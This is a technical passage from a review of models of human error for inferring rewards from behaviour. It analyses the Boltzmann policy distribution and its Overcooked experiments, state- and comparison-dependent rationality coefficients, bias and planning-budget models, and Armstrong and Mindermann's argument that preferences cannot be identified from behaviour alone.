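Suppose the analyst considers only two reward functions, initially equally likely. β times the gap is 2 under both, but the first favours road A and the second favours road B. Under the Boltzmann model, each trip along A multiplies the odds for the first reward function by exp(2), or about 7.4. After four such trips the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

With α = 0.2, the BPD gives odds of 3.9 to 1 after one trip and 6.1 to 1 after four, and the odds never exceed 7.4 to 1. Even an endless run of trips along A can show at most that the commuter's policy is "always take A", which is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable under the first reward as under the second. The Boltzmann model gives those same odds after a single trip (own derivation).

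The same limit applies to the earlier calculation of a habit, in which the analyst had a standard normal prior on the gap d and watched the commuter take road A every day. Take d to be the gap in return between always choosing A and always choosing B. Under the BPD, the most probable value satisfies

d = β̂ × (predicted probability of A after the trips − predicted probability of A before them),

with both predictions made for a gap of d. The second probability is at least one half when A is better, so the estimate can never exceed β̂/2. The table uses β̂ = 1 (own calculation).

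| Model | 1 trip | 4 trips | 20 trips | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | 0.40 | 1.04 | 2.13 | none |
| BPD, α close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| BPD, α = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BPD, α = 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

For a commuter who chose once and never reconsidered, 0.40 was the right answer after any number of trips. The BPD with a small α stays close to 0.40, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how much to discount each repetition. The prior is still necessary, because without one the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is under the Boltzmann rule.

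The disadvantage of the BPD is that one person's behaviour in one state can never reveal much about her reward. Suppose the commuter reconsiders every morning and takes road A on 80% of a thousand days. The Boltzmann model with β̂ = 1 gives an estimate of 1.38, which is right if her β is 1. Under the BPD with α = 0.2, the 80% is her policy, which is a single draw from the distribution, and the estimate is about 0.25 (own calculation). An analyst who uses the BPD needs data from more people, who each draw their own policy, or from more states.

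Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had already separated learning a policy from learning a reward in this way. They called the softmax form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and suggested a prior on how close to optimal the person's policy is. Their method first estimates the policy from the record. Then, for each possible ε, it spreads probability over the reward functions under which that policy falls short of optimal by less than ε from every starting state. More repetitions make the estimate of the policy more precise but don't shrink the remaining uncertainty about ε, so here too they can provide only a limited amount of evidence about the reward.

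### The base distribution is an assumption about people

The base distribution looks neutral because it treats all actions and states alike. But its predictions depend on how the modeller lists them.

The prediction depends on how the modeller divides up the states. In the two-road example, the exponent was −2 and the first prediction for A was 0.20. If the modeller distinguishes rainy mornings from dry ones, and both are equally common and the weather affects neither road, each kind of morning contributes half of the return. The exponent is then −1 in each state, and the first prediction rises to 0.33. A habit observed on dry mornings also has no effect on the prediction for rainy ones (own calculation). The Boltzmann model's prediction would be the same with or without the distinction.

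More generally, if actions don't affect which states come next, the return is a sum with one term per state, and the BPD splits into a separate distribution for each state (own derivation). Seeing the commuter misjudge one junction then gives no information about how they will act at an almost identical one. Laidlaw and Dragan motivated their model partly by the observation that people act similarly in similar situations, but the definition has no measure of similarity. It links states only when the return does, as when turning back halfway round an obstacle would waste the steps already taken. A neural network that approximates the BPD may generalise between similar states, but this would come from the network rather than the definition.

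The BPD and the Boltzmann rule both have a problem when similar actions are listed separately. In Pitis's example of the paraphrased replies, they give the same average probabilities. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for trajectories in *LESS is More*, dividing each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories. If three of four equally good trajectories are practically identical, the fourth then gets half of the probability instead of a quarter (own calculation). *LESS is More* reports that this correction came closer to the proportions observed in people's choices. A modeller could adjust the base distribution in a similar way, but would have to supply the measure of similarity.

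The BPD also violates the axioms from which Pitis derives the Boltzmann rule, because its log-odds aren't proportional to the difference in value. With α = 0.2, an exponent of −2 gives first-choice log-odds of −1.4, and an exponent of −10 gives −3.8 (own calculation). This is only a weak objection to the BPD as a description of people, since the axioms are meant as a standard for artificial agents.

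A more serious limitation is that the BPD can represent the persistent errors described earlier, but not the biases that most people share. Its base distribution doesn't favour any kind of mistake. It treats each person's errors as independent of everyone else's, and better policies are always more common than equally deterministic worse ones. If everybody overrates the river road, the BPD can learn to predict each commuter, but an analyst who uses it to infer a shared reward will conclude that the river road is better.

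A modeller with some human data can learn people's starting point instead of assuming it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses in Minecraft, and compared eight models of the builders. The table shows three of them. The first column is the average negative log probability the model gave to the person's actual action when the person was building alone, so lower is better. The second is how much of the house was finished after ten minutes.

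| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House finished |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Planning that starts from the imitation model | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted actions worse than a uniform guess among the game's more than 20,000 actions. A uniform guess would score about 10 (own calculation). The third model predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation and built at close to human speed.

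The comparison had only five players, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not include the BPD in it. The results do suggest that knowing the reward isn't enough and that a realistic starting point helps a lot. But learning that starting point requires recordings of people in the same environment, and the BPD was designed to work without such recordings.

### A coefficient for policies is not a coefficient for choices

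The BPD and the Boltzmann model both had an exponent of −2 in the two-road example, but their values of β may differ because β multiplies a different loss in each. In the Boltzmann model, that loss is the value lost by choosing the worse road once, while in the BPD it is the return lost by following a worse policy from then on.

Suppose road A gives 0.02 less reward per trip than the other road, the discount factor is 0.99 per trip, and β = 1. The Boltzmann model considers a single trip and gives A a probability of 49.5%. The BPD considers the whole policy. Always taking A loses 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the BPD with α = 0.2 gives A a probability of 20% (own calculation). The factor of 100 comes from the discount factor, so if a modeller assumed a longer horizon, the same β would describe a more careful person.

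Laidlaw and Dragan set the temperature to 0.1 in both models. This is a reasonable simplification, but it doesn't make the two simulated people equally rational. Similarly, a β measured from individual choices in a calibration task can't be used in the BPD unless it is converted.

The difference also affects which mistakes the model predicts. Changing the policy in one state changes the return roughly in proportion to how often the person visits that state. If the commuter drives to work 200 times a year and to the seaside once, and a wrong turn loses the same reward on either trip, the exponent for the commute is 200 times as large (own derivation). The BPD therefore predicts that she will make far fewer mistakes on the commute. This is plausible insofar as people have more reason to fix errors they would otherwise repeat, but unexamined habits are also most common in daily routines.

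Planning and carrying out a plan may need separate coefficients, because a person can be better at one than the other. A driver might choose a sensible route but drive it clumsily, for example. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models a demonstrator who first picks a strategy and then executes it, with a separate Boltzmann distribution and coefficient for each stage.

### Very poor policies

Laidlaw and Dragan point out that their model, like Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are probably close to optimal, and that neither model may work well for someone who is far from optimal. At their temperature of 0.1, lowering a policy's return by 1 reduces its density relative to the base distribution by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

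The BPD can recover from this when predicting behaviour in a single state. With an exponent of −10 against road A and α = 0.2, the predicted probability of A is 2% at first, 14% after one trip along A and 55% after four. The Boltzmann model stays at 0.005% (own calculation). Recovery is slower when someone makes large mistakes in many states. If the states are separate, as in the junction example, the analyst has to learn each mistake from scratch and will predict nearly optimal behaviour at every new junction.

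Reward inference is less protected from habits. Repeated choices can shift the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most exp(2) when the exponent is 2, but exp(10) when it is 10. Suppose the exponent is 10, the commuter always takes the worse road, and the analyst is choosing between her true reward function and its opposite. Enough trips will bring the odds to nearly 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong one (own calculation). The BPD therefore keeps a habit from distorting the inferred reward much only when the reward lost through the habit is small compared with 1/β.

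## Computing the policy distribution and testing it on human play

The Boltzmann policy distribution has an exact formula for a choice between two roads. A game can have many thousands of states, and a policy gives action probabilities for each one, so no program can sum over all the policies. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximated the distribution with neural networks, then tested it on simulated and recorded behaviour.

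### A network that generates policies

Laidlaw and Dragan use a network f that takes the current state s and a vector z of random numbers, and outputs the probability of each action:

π(· | s) = f(s, z).

The program draws z once from a standard normal distribution and keeps it fixed for the whole episode, so each z gives a complete policy.

Training should bring the distribution of generated policies, q, as close as possible to the BPD. Minimising the KL divergence from q to the BPD is the same as maximising

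E[β J(π)] + H(q),

where the average E runs over the generated policies and H(q) is the entropy of q. The first term favours policies with a high return. The second favours diversity, and without it the network would produce the best policy for every z.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can increase the return. The entropy is harder to increase, because the program can draw policies from q but cannot calculate their probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan rewrite the entropy as a constant minus KL(q ‖ p_base), where p_base is the base distribution. Keeping q close to p_base then keeps the policies diverse.

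To estimate this divergence, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell generated policies from policies drawn from the base distribution. It gives each policy a score d(π) that minimises

E_q[log(1 + exp(−d(π)))] + E_base[log(1 + exp(d(π)))].

A perfectly trained discriminator gives the score log[q(π)/p_base(π)], and the average of this score over q is the divergence. The generating network therefore maximises E[β J(π) − d(π)], where d(π) is the discriminator's score for π, while the discriminator keeps adjusting its scores.

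When training has fully succeeded, β J(π) − d(π) is the same for every policy. If it were higher for one policy, the network could improve the objective by generating that policy more often, which would raise the policy's score d(π) until the advantage disappeared. A policy whose return is 1 higher than another's is therefore exp(β) times as common relative to the base distribution, as the definition requires (own derivation).

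### Costs and weak points of the approximation

For Overcooked, the paper lists 500 training iterations of 100,000 steps each, or 50 million steps per kitchen layout. At the speed of the recorded human games, about 6.7 steps per second, this is 87 days of continuous play (own calculation). The example command in Laidlaw and Dragan's published code runs for 2,000 iterations, so anyone repeating the work would need to check which setting produced the results.

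Training was also unstable. The discriminator classifies a policy from a sequence of only ten states and actions, about 1.5 seconds of play, because longer sequences made the two kinds of policy too easy to distinguish. The base distribution treats a person's errors in different situations as independent. The network could nevertheless correlate errors in two situations that never occur that close together, and the discriminator would not detect it (own derivation).

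Minimising KL(q ‖ BPD) rather than KL(BPD ‖ q) strongly penalises generating policies that are rare under the BPD, but only weakly penalises omitting common ones. The network may therefore represent a narrower range of people than the BPD does.

### Predicting the next action

To predict what a particular person will do, the analyst has to work out which values of z fit their actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods.

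Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior over z with an independent normal distribution for each component. After every observed action, the program adjusts the means and standard deviations by one gradient step. The method is slow and cannot represent two separate clusters of plausible policies. If a person might be either a habitual left-turner or a habitual right-turner, the approximation may have to cover only one possibility or blend the two.

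Their other method avoids z. They sampled 50,000 policies from the network, played an episode with each, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict every action from the current state and the history. The best possible prediction is the average over all the policies, weighted by how well each fits the history. With enough episodes, the transformer should therefore approximate Bayesian inference without computing a posterior.

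### Simulated apple-pickers

The first experiment used a small gridworld in which a person repeatedly walks around an obstacle to an apple tree and back to a basket. After training, one of the two components of the vector z controlled the direction on the way to the tree, and the other controlled the direction on the way back.

Laidlaw and Dragan simulated people who had a usual direction for each half of the trip and followed it with a probability, called consistency, between 0.5 and 1. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability a model gave to the action taken. The BPD predicted better than the Boltzmann model at every level of consistency and did especially well for the most consistent people.

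It did better even at a consistency of 0.5, where the direction is random and so there is no habit to learn. The table shows how much a model can gain at each fork by remembering the person's usual direction, if both directions are equally common in the population (own calculation).

| Consistency | Largest possible reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
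| 1 | 0.69 |

The advantage at 0.5 must therefore have another source. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that their simulated people always walk straight to the tree and back, while the Boltzmann model assigns some probability to their turning round halfway. This presumably also accounts for part of the BPD's advantage at higher levels of consistency. The simulated people also had exactly the kind of habit the BPD assumes, so the experiment mainly confirms that the approximation works.

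### Recorded play in Overcooked

The second experiment used recordings that Carroll and colleagues had made of pairs of people playing Overcooked. Each game lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, and took place in one of three kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring or Forced Coordination. At each step, the models predicted the player's next action from everything that had happened so far. The reward was known, since the players' task was to deliver soup.

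Laidlaw and Dragan compared the BPD with three other models: a Boltzmann-rational policy, a policy trained by PPO to play as well as possible with a copy of itself, and a behaviour-cloning network, which learns to imitate recordings of other human games.

Neither the Boltzmann policy nor the self-play policy predicted people's actions better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The BPD with the transformer came close to behaviour cloning, and the variational version did worse. The paper shows these results as bar charts without printed values. Random guessing among the six actions gives a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79 (own calculation).

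For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan also show one state that a player reached several times, taking the same poor action each time. The BPD learned to predict that action, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one. These examples were selected, but they illustrate the BPD's intended advantage well.

The BPD and the cloned model reached similar scores using different information. The cloned model was trained on many other players but did not adapt to the one it was predicting, whereas the BPD had no data from other players but could learn from the player's own earlier actions. The BPD was also at a small disadvantage because both players in its simulated episodes shared one z. The transformer could therefore learn to treat the partner's behaviour as evidence about the player's own policy, but the partners in the recordings were two different people.

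### Most of the actions were "stay"

An appendix to the paper reports that more than half of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing for that step. This is to be expected at nearly seven steps per second, because people can't make a new decision that quickly. A model can therefore score well even if its predictions don't depend on what is happening in the game. If 60% of actions were "stay", a model that always gave it a probability of 60% and divided the rest equally among the other actions would have a cross-entropy of 1.32, well below the 1.79 for random guessing (own calculation).

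Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the comparison without these steps. The Boltzmann model then predicted people's actions better than before, but still not as well as the BPD or behaviour cloning. The BPD's cross-entropy remained similar to behaviour cloning's, but its most likely action was correct slightly less often.

The researchers also tested a version of the BPD with no reward information. They drew policies from the base distribution alone and trained a transformer on them in the same way. This model predicted about as well as the BPD and behaviour cloning on the full recordings, but poorly on recordings without the "stay" steps.

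This is probably because a player who stays put may face the same state again at the next step, and the base distribution gives more probability to actions the player has already taken in that state. With α = 0.2 and six equally likely actions, the predicted probability of "stay" in an unchanged state rises from 17% to 55% after one observation, and to 81% after four (own calculation). The headline result therefore mainly shows that predicting repetition helps. The comparison without "stay" provides the evidence that the reward also helps, and is the better test of the BPD as a whole.

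The Boltzmann model was also at a disadvantage because nobody fitted its coefficient to human play. Laidlaw and Dragan chose its temperature of 0.1 by the return it gave, which measures how well the simulated player cooks rather than how closely it resembles people. At β = 0 the model is the same as random guessing, so the best-fitting coefficient would have done at least as well as chance on the data used to fit it. No coefficient would have let the model learn a player's repeated mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from those mistakes and how much from a poor value of β.

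Their code also obtains the Boltzmann policy by running PPO with an entropy bonus. In its usual form, this bonus applies only to the randomness of the current action. The exact soft-optimal policy also accounts for the randomness of later actions, so the two policies may differ.

### Changing the settings

The transformer predicted people less well in all three kitchens with α = 1 instead of 0.2. This supports the assumption that players are consistent, although much of that consistency may again have come from players repeatedly staying in place.

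Reducing z from 1,000 components to 100 made the variational predictions worse, but not the transformer's. Laidlaw and Dragan then searched directly for the values of z that best fitted the human recordings, and even these could not match the transformer. So the transformer predicted people better than the policies that had produced its training data. The researchers suggest that it may generalise well to unfamiliar behaviour. If so, its accuracy partly reflects that ability, and not only how well the BPD describes people.

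They also trained a network from scratch during each game, updating it after each of the player's actions. Like the BPD, this method needs no earlier recordings of people, but its predictions were generally worse. Learning from the player's own actions was therefore not enough to match the BPD without a good starting point.

### Cooperation with a simulated partner

In the third experiment, Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial players, which they call robots, to cook with a partner. One robot trained with the Boltzmann policy as its partner. Another trained with a partner whose policy was drawn from the BPD anew in each episode. For comparison, they also trained a robot with a cloned human policy as its partner, and used the self-play policy and the cloned policy themselves as robots.

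All the robots then played with the same test partner, a policy cloned from human recordings that the researchers had held back. The robots trained with the Boltzmann policy tended to score poorly, and those trained with the BPD scored higher in all three kitchens. The BPD-trained robots did not always beat the robot trained with a cloned human, and in Forced Coordination, for example, they did not. The abstract's claim that the BPD works "equally as well" as imitation is therefore slightly overstated.

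Some of the BPD robots could remember their partner's earlier actions. This made little difference, although it should have helped them adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with memory are hard to train. PPO failed when they trained one directly, so they gave the robot the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict people.

Another reason may be that the test partner was a single policy fitted to many people at once, so it probably mixed their habits and gave a robot less to adapt to than a real person would. Either way, the improvement over the Boltzmann robots did not depend on memory and more likely came from practising with a variety of imperfect partners.

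Using a simulated partner also limits what can be concluded from the scores. Laidlaw and Dragan cite Carroll and colleagues' finding that scores with such a partner correlated well with scores with real people. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the movements of cloned and real players in Overcooked and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human behaviour. It concludes that tests with clones cannot compare methods comprehensively.

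### From prediction to reward inference

Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work but argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

This argument is too strong, because a wrong coefficient can ruin predictions from a known reward and still leave the inferred reward correct up to its scale. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 and prefers one road by 1, so she takes it 73% of the time. A model given this gap but with β̂ = 10 predicts that she takes it 99.995% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 2.69, worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss. But if the analyst uses the same β̂ to infer the gap from her choices, the model matches the 73% rate exactly with a gap of 0.1, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the true size (own calculation).

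Reward inference depends on how much the probability of the behaviour changes from one candidate reward to another, so good prediction isn't enough for it either. The version of the BPD without a reward predicted the full recordings about as well as the BPD itself, but it can't be used to infer what a player wants because its predictions are the same for every reward function. The Overcooked experiments did not measure this change in probability, since they used only one reward.

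The existing method could be extended to calculate the probability of the whole record of observed actions under each candidate reward. An analyst would train a policy network and a transformer for each reward, then multiply the probabilities that the transformer assigned to the observed actions. Because a transformer's predicted probabilities always add up to 1, the analyst would not need to calculate the constant that normalises the BPD's density for each reward (own derivation).

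With 64 candidate rewards, as in the experiments by Chan's team, training the policy networks alone would take 3.2 billion steps at the paper's settings. A network that took the reward as an extra input might need fewer steps. Small errors would also accumulate. If one transformer's log probabilities were too high by an average of 0.01 per action, the error over 1,200 steps would multiply the odds for its reward by exp(12), or about 160,000 (own calculation). So an approximation could predict the next action well enough but be much too rough to compare rewards.

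### Later work

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used the BPD to infer rewards or independently repeated the Overcooked experiments. Later papers mostly mention the model without testing it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, describes it as research that could have many uses "if successful", and proposes letting β vary between states instead. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, list the BPD among the behaviour models that reward inference can assume, but avoid choosing one. They instead train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour.

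The later *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) also draws practice partners from a network with a random input, to train Overcooked players. Its network learns from a population of simulated players or from human recordings, whereas the BPD's network learns from the reward and the base distribution.

The most relevant later evidence comes from the Minecraft house-building experiments, although they did not include the BPD. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AI assistant with each of eight builder models, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistant cannot see the plan of the house and has to infer it from the builder's actions, so the task includes a form of reward inference. The assistants trained with the two builder models that only maximised reward, one of which approximated Boltzmann rationality, performed worst. The best assistants were trained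 with models that combined planning with imitation of people.

This supports the expectation that a more realistic model of people helps an assistant infer what they want. But the builders also differed in speed. The approximately Boltzmann-rational builder finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, so an assistant training beside it had much less time to be useful. The trial with 16 human participants used only one of the assistants trained on a human model, so it can't separate these explanations.

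The same project gives some independent support for the BPD's main premise, that a person's past actions help to predict the next one. Without the layers that store the builder's history, the imitation model's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 when people built alone. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can represent a mixture of different people's policies and so account for differences in skill. A builder's history also shows what she is currently doing, such as finishing a row of blocks, so the benefit of memory need not come from repeated mistakes.

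## Other models of structured error

The BPD represents repeated mistakes by giving each person a whole policy. Other models change other parts of the Boltzmann rule. Some let the coefficient vary, some describe how people actually plan, and some try to learn that description from data. All of them can fit behaviour that a single β cannot, but each also gives the analyst another way to explain the same choices, which can make the reward harder to identify.

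### A coefficient that varies between states

If the commuter is alert in the morning and tired in the evening, the obvious remedy is to give her two coefficients. Lerner generalises this by making β a function of the state. Written with rewards instead of costs, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(Σ β(s) r(s)),

where the sum runs over the states she visits. Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of features of the state.

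The formula contains β(s) and r(s) only as a product, so someone with a varying coefficient behaves exactly like someone with a coefficient of 1 everywhere and a reward function of β(s) r(s). This ambiguity affects only the overall scale of the inferred reward when β is constant, but when β varies, it affects each state separately and can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose the commuter gets a reward of 1.5 from the time she saves on the motorway and 1 from the view on the river road, but her coefficient is 1 where she gains the time and 2 where she sees the view. She takes the river road on 62% of days, although the motorway is better by 0.5 (own calculation). An analyst could not tell from her choices that she doesn't prefer the river road.

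A low β(s) in this formula makes the commuter neglect the rewards in state s rather than choose carelessly there. To model carelessness, β(s) should multiply the action values in state s. With this change, the best action in each state remains the most likely under softmax over Q*. By Skalse and Abate's weaker robustness result, an analyst who wrongly assumes a constant coefficient would still infer the right optimal policy from unlimited data, but not the right trade-offs between states (own derivation).

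Lerner points out that reward and coefficient are redundant for a single person, and therefore assumes several people who share a reward function but differ in β(s). This helps only if β(s) has a restricted form. If everyone's coefficient can take any value in any state, the analyst can double the reward in one state, halve everyone's coefficient there, and predict the same behaviour (own derivation). There is little evidence for the method so far. It recovered the weights of agents that Lerner simulated with the same model in a small gridworld. Lerner planned tests on Overcooked recordings from 88 people but did not run them.

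### A coefficient for each comparison

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a paper from May 2026, sets β separately for every comparison between two answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the labeller's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns this into a coefficient, β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))), where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it.
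3. The researchers train a reward model on the comparisons, using each comparison's own β in the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. They train a language model to score highly on that reward model.

On the larger of two data sets, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. With these values, β drops sharply as D passes 0.40, from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5 (own calculation).

Both data sets consist of questions that provoke known biases, such as anchoring on an early number or continuing to fund a failing project because of money already spent. The smaller one has 205 questions, and the larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated the preference labels instead of collecting them from people, and usually set three out of four to favor the biased answer over the correct one. The table shows how often the trained model answered held-out CogBias questions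 correctly. Before this training, the model scored 42.4%.

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, a fixed coefficient of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as a coefficient of 1. When the reward gap is zero, each label moves the estimate towards the answer it marks as better, in proportion to its β. The fitted gap therefore favours the correct answer only if the coefficients of the correct labels add up to more than those of the biased labels (own derivation). If all labels have the same β, three biased labels always outweigh one correct label. With coefficients of 0.05 for biased labels and 0.95 for correct ones, the totals are 0.15 and 0.95, so the fitted gap favours the correct answer.

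A varying coefficient can thus reverse a wrong conclusion, which no single value can do. This works only if some of the labels are right and the judge can identify which ones. When the researchers let β depend only on whether the question invited a bias, not on the labeller's answer, accuracy on the smaller data set fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. The calculation predicts this, because biased and correct labels on the same question then get equal coefficients.

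The method therefore depends heavily on the judge, whose task is close to deciding which answer is right. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, it improved by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples per bias to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and inverted those scores. The experiment shows that a good judge can correct for bad labels, but real labellers' biases may be much harder to spot than those in answers chosen to display a known bias. On the smaller data set, which had 21 test questions, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

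The judge also affects the scale of the rewards. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.39 when all their comparisons get β = 1 and about 28 when they all get β = 0.05 (own calculation). Giving suspect comparisons less weight in the training loss would reduce their influence without this side effect.

If the analyst instead fitted a free β to each comparison from the choices themselves, any positive gap would explain the 80%, with β equal to 1.39 divided by the gap. The analyst could then infer from the choices only which answer people prefer.

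### Models of particular biases

An analyst can model the mistake itself instead of adjusting β. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. Its simulated people follow a softmax rule but discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so they can change their minds as rewards get closer. With k = 1 per day, they value $110 tomorrow at only $55 and prefer $100 today, but they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

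Suppose a doughnut is worth 4, and a meal at a vegetarian café two steps past the doughnut shop is worth 7. Three steps before the shop, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the meal at 1.17, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, the values are 4 and 2.33, so she stops for a doughnut (own calculation). Evans and colleagues call her Naive if she doesn't foresee this change. A Sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

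In the example that Evans and colleagues use, the Naive person eats at a doughnut shop even though another branch was closer to her starting point. Her route suggests that she does not prefer doughnuts, but an analyst who looks only at where she eats will conclude that she does. Their method uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and the Naive or Sophisticated type jointly. In one test, a person ate doughnuts in two episodes and took the long detour to the café in a third. The method gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

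Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. The paper gives a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but if each person gave one answer, that figure is the standard error and the margin is about 14 points (own calculation), so opinion may well have been evenly split. The comparison also can't show that the inferred preference was correct, because the diner wasn't real. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

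Their model can represent a persistent, directional error if that error is on the analyst's list. Assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

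A longer list of possible biases makes such errors less likely but leaves more explanations open. Someone who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding temptation, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Identifying the bias doesn't determine the scale of the utilities either, since choices still depend only on the product of the utilities and the noise coefficient (own derivation). Evans and colleagues put bounds on both, and these bounds set the scale.

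### Limited planning effort

Many mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same error rate for any two decisions with the same gap in value between the options, even if one decision is obvious and the other takes an hour to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star is hard to find, she goes to the blue one. A model that allows for limited search can explain her choice without assuming that she prefers blue.

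Their model assumes that a person plans with a procedure that she can stop at any time and still get an answer, such as looking one more step ahead on each round. The number of rounds is her budget. Her budget varies from decision to decision, following a distribution specific to her or her group, and the analyst averages over the possible budgets. This takes little computation, because a search of twenty rounds also produces the results of every shorter search.

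In the first test, simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits of unknown value. The budget model predicted 44% of their actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The agents followed the same model that was being tested, so this mainly shows that the method can work. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards, so knowing how far an agent plans was not enough to infer its rewards correctly.

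The advantage almost disappeared with human data. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out of three, the budget model identified the colour 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied a different search setting.

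The inferred budgets are better evidence for the model. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games that allowed more time per move. But neither human test involved an unknown reward function. Chess players want to win, and Jacob and colleagues learned the value of positions from about 6 million moves before fitting any budgets. In the colour game, the unknown was which colour the speaker meant.

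The maze test determines the reward scale only because of the formula the researchers assumed. That formula uses each exit's reward twice, once as the exit's value and once to set how much attention the agent gives the exit from a distance. Doubling all the rewards would therefore change the behaviour in a way that no coefficient could undo. With a planner that only adds up rewards over a limited horizon, the scale would again be undetermined (own derivation).

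### Can behaviour reveal the planner as well?

All these models assume the form of the mistake, so it is natural to hope that enough data could reveal the form too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. Their argument runs as follows:

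1. The person's policy is p(R), and the analyst sees only the policy.
2. The analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation adds nothing.
3. The planner could be anything. For every reward function there is then a planner that produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
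4. The resulting mistakes can be expensive. Whatever the analyst does, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Let the complexity of an explanation be the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every planner and reward together determine the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and some absurd pairs are about that simple. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
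6. A sensible explanation, which describes the person's real aims and biases, is more complex than the absurd ones. It also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which no observation can supply. They compare this to Hume's claim that facts alone never establish what ought to be. The commuter would take the river road every morning whether she liked it, followed a habit without caring, or hated it and reliably chose what she hated.

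They distinguish this problem from the ambiguity of scale, which they consider harmless. It also differs from ambiguities that disappear once the analyst has watched a person who acts optimally in enough environments. When the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity.

### Replies to the argument

The third step is valid, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its proof trivial. The steps about simplicity are less secure, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. They concede that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They claim only that their result holds in "reasonable" languages, and say that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This concession matters little for the mirror image, because reversing two signs takes very little code in any ordinary language.

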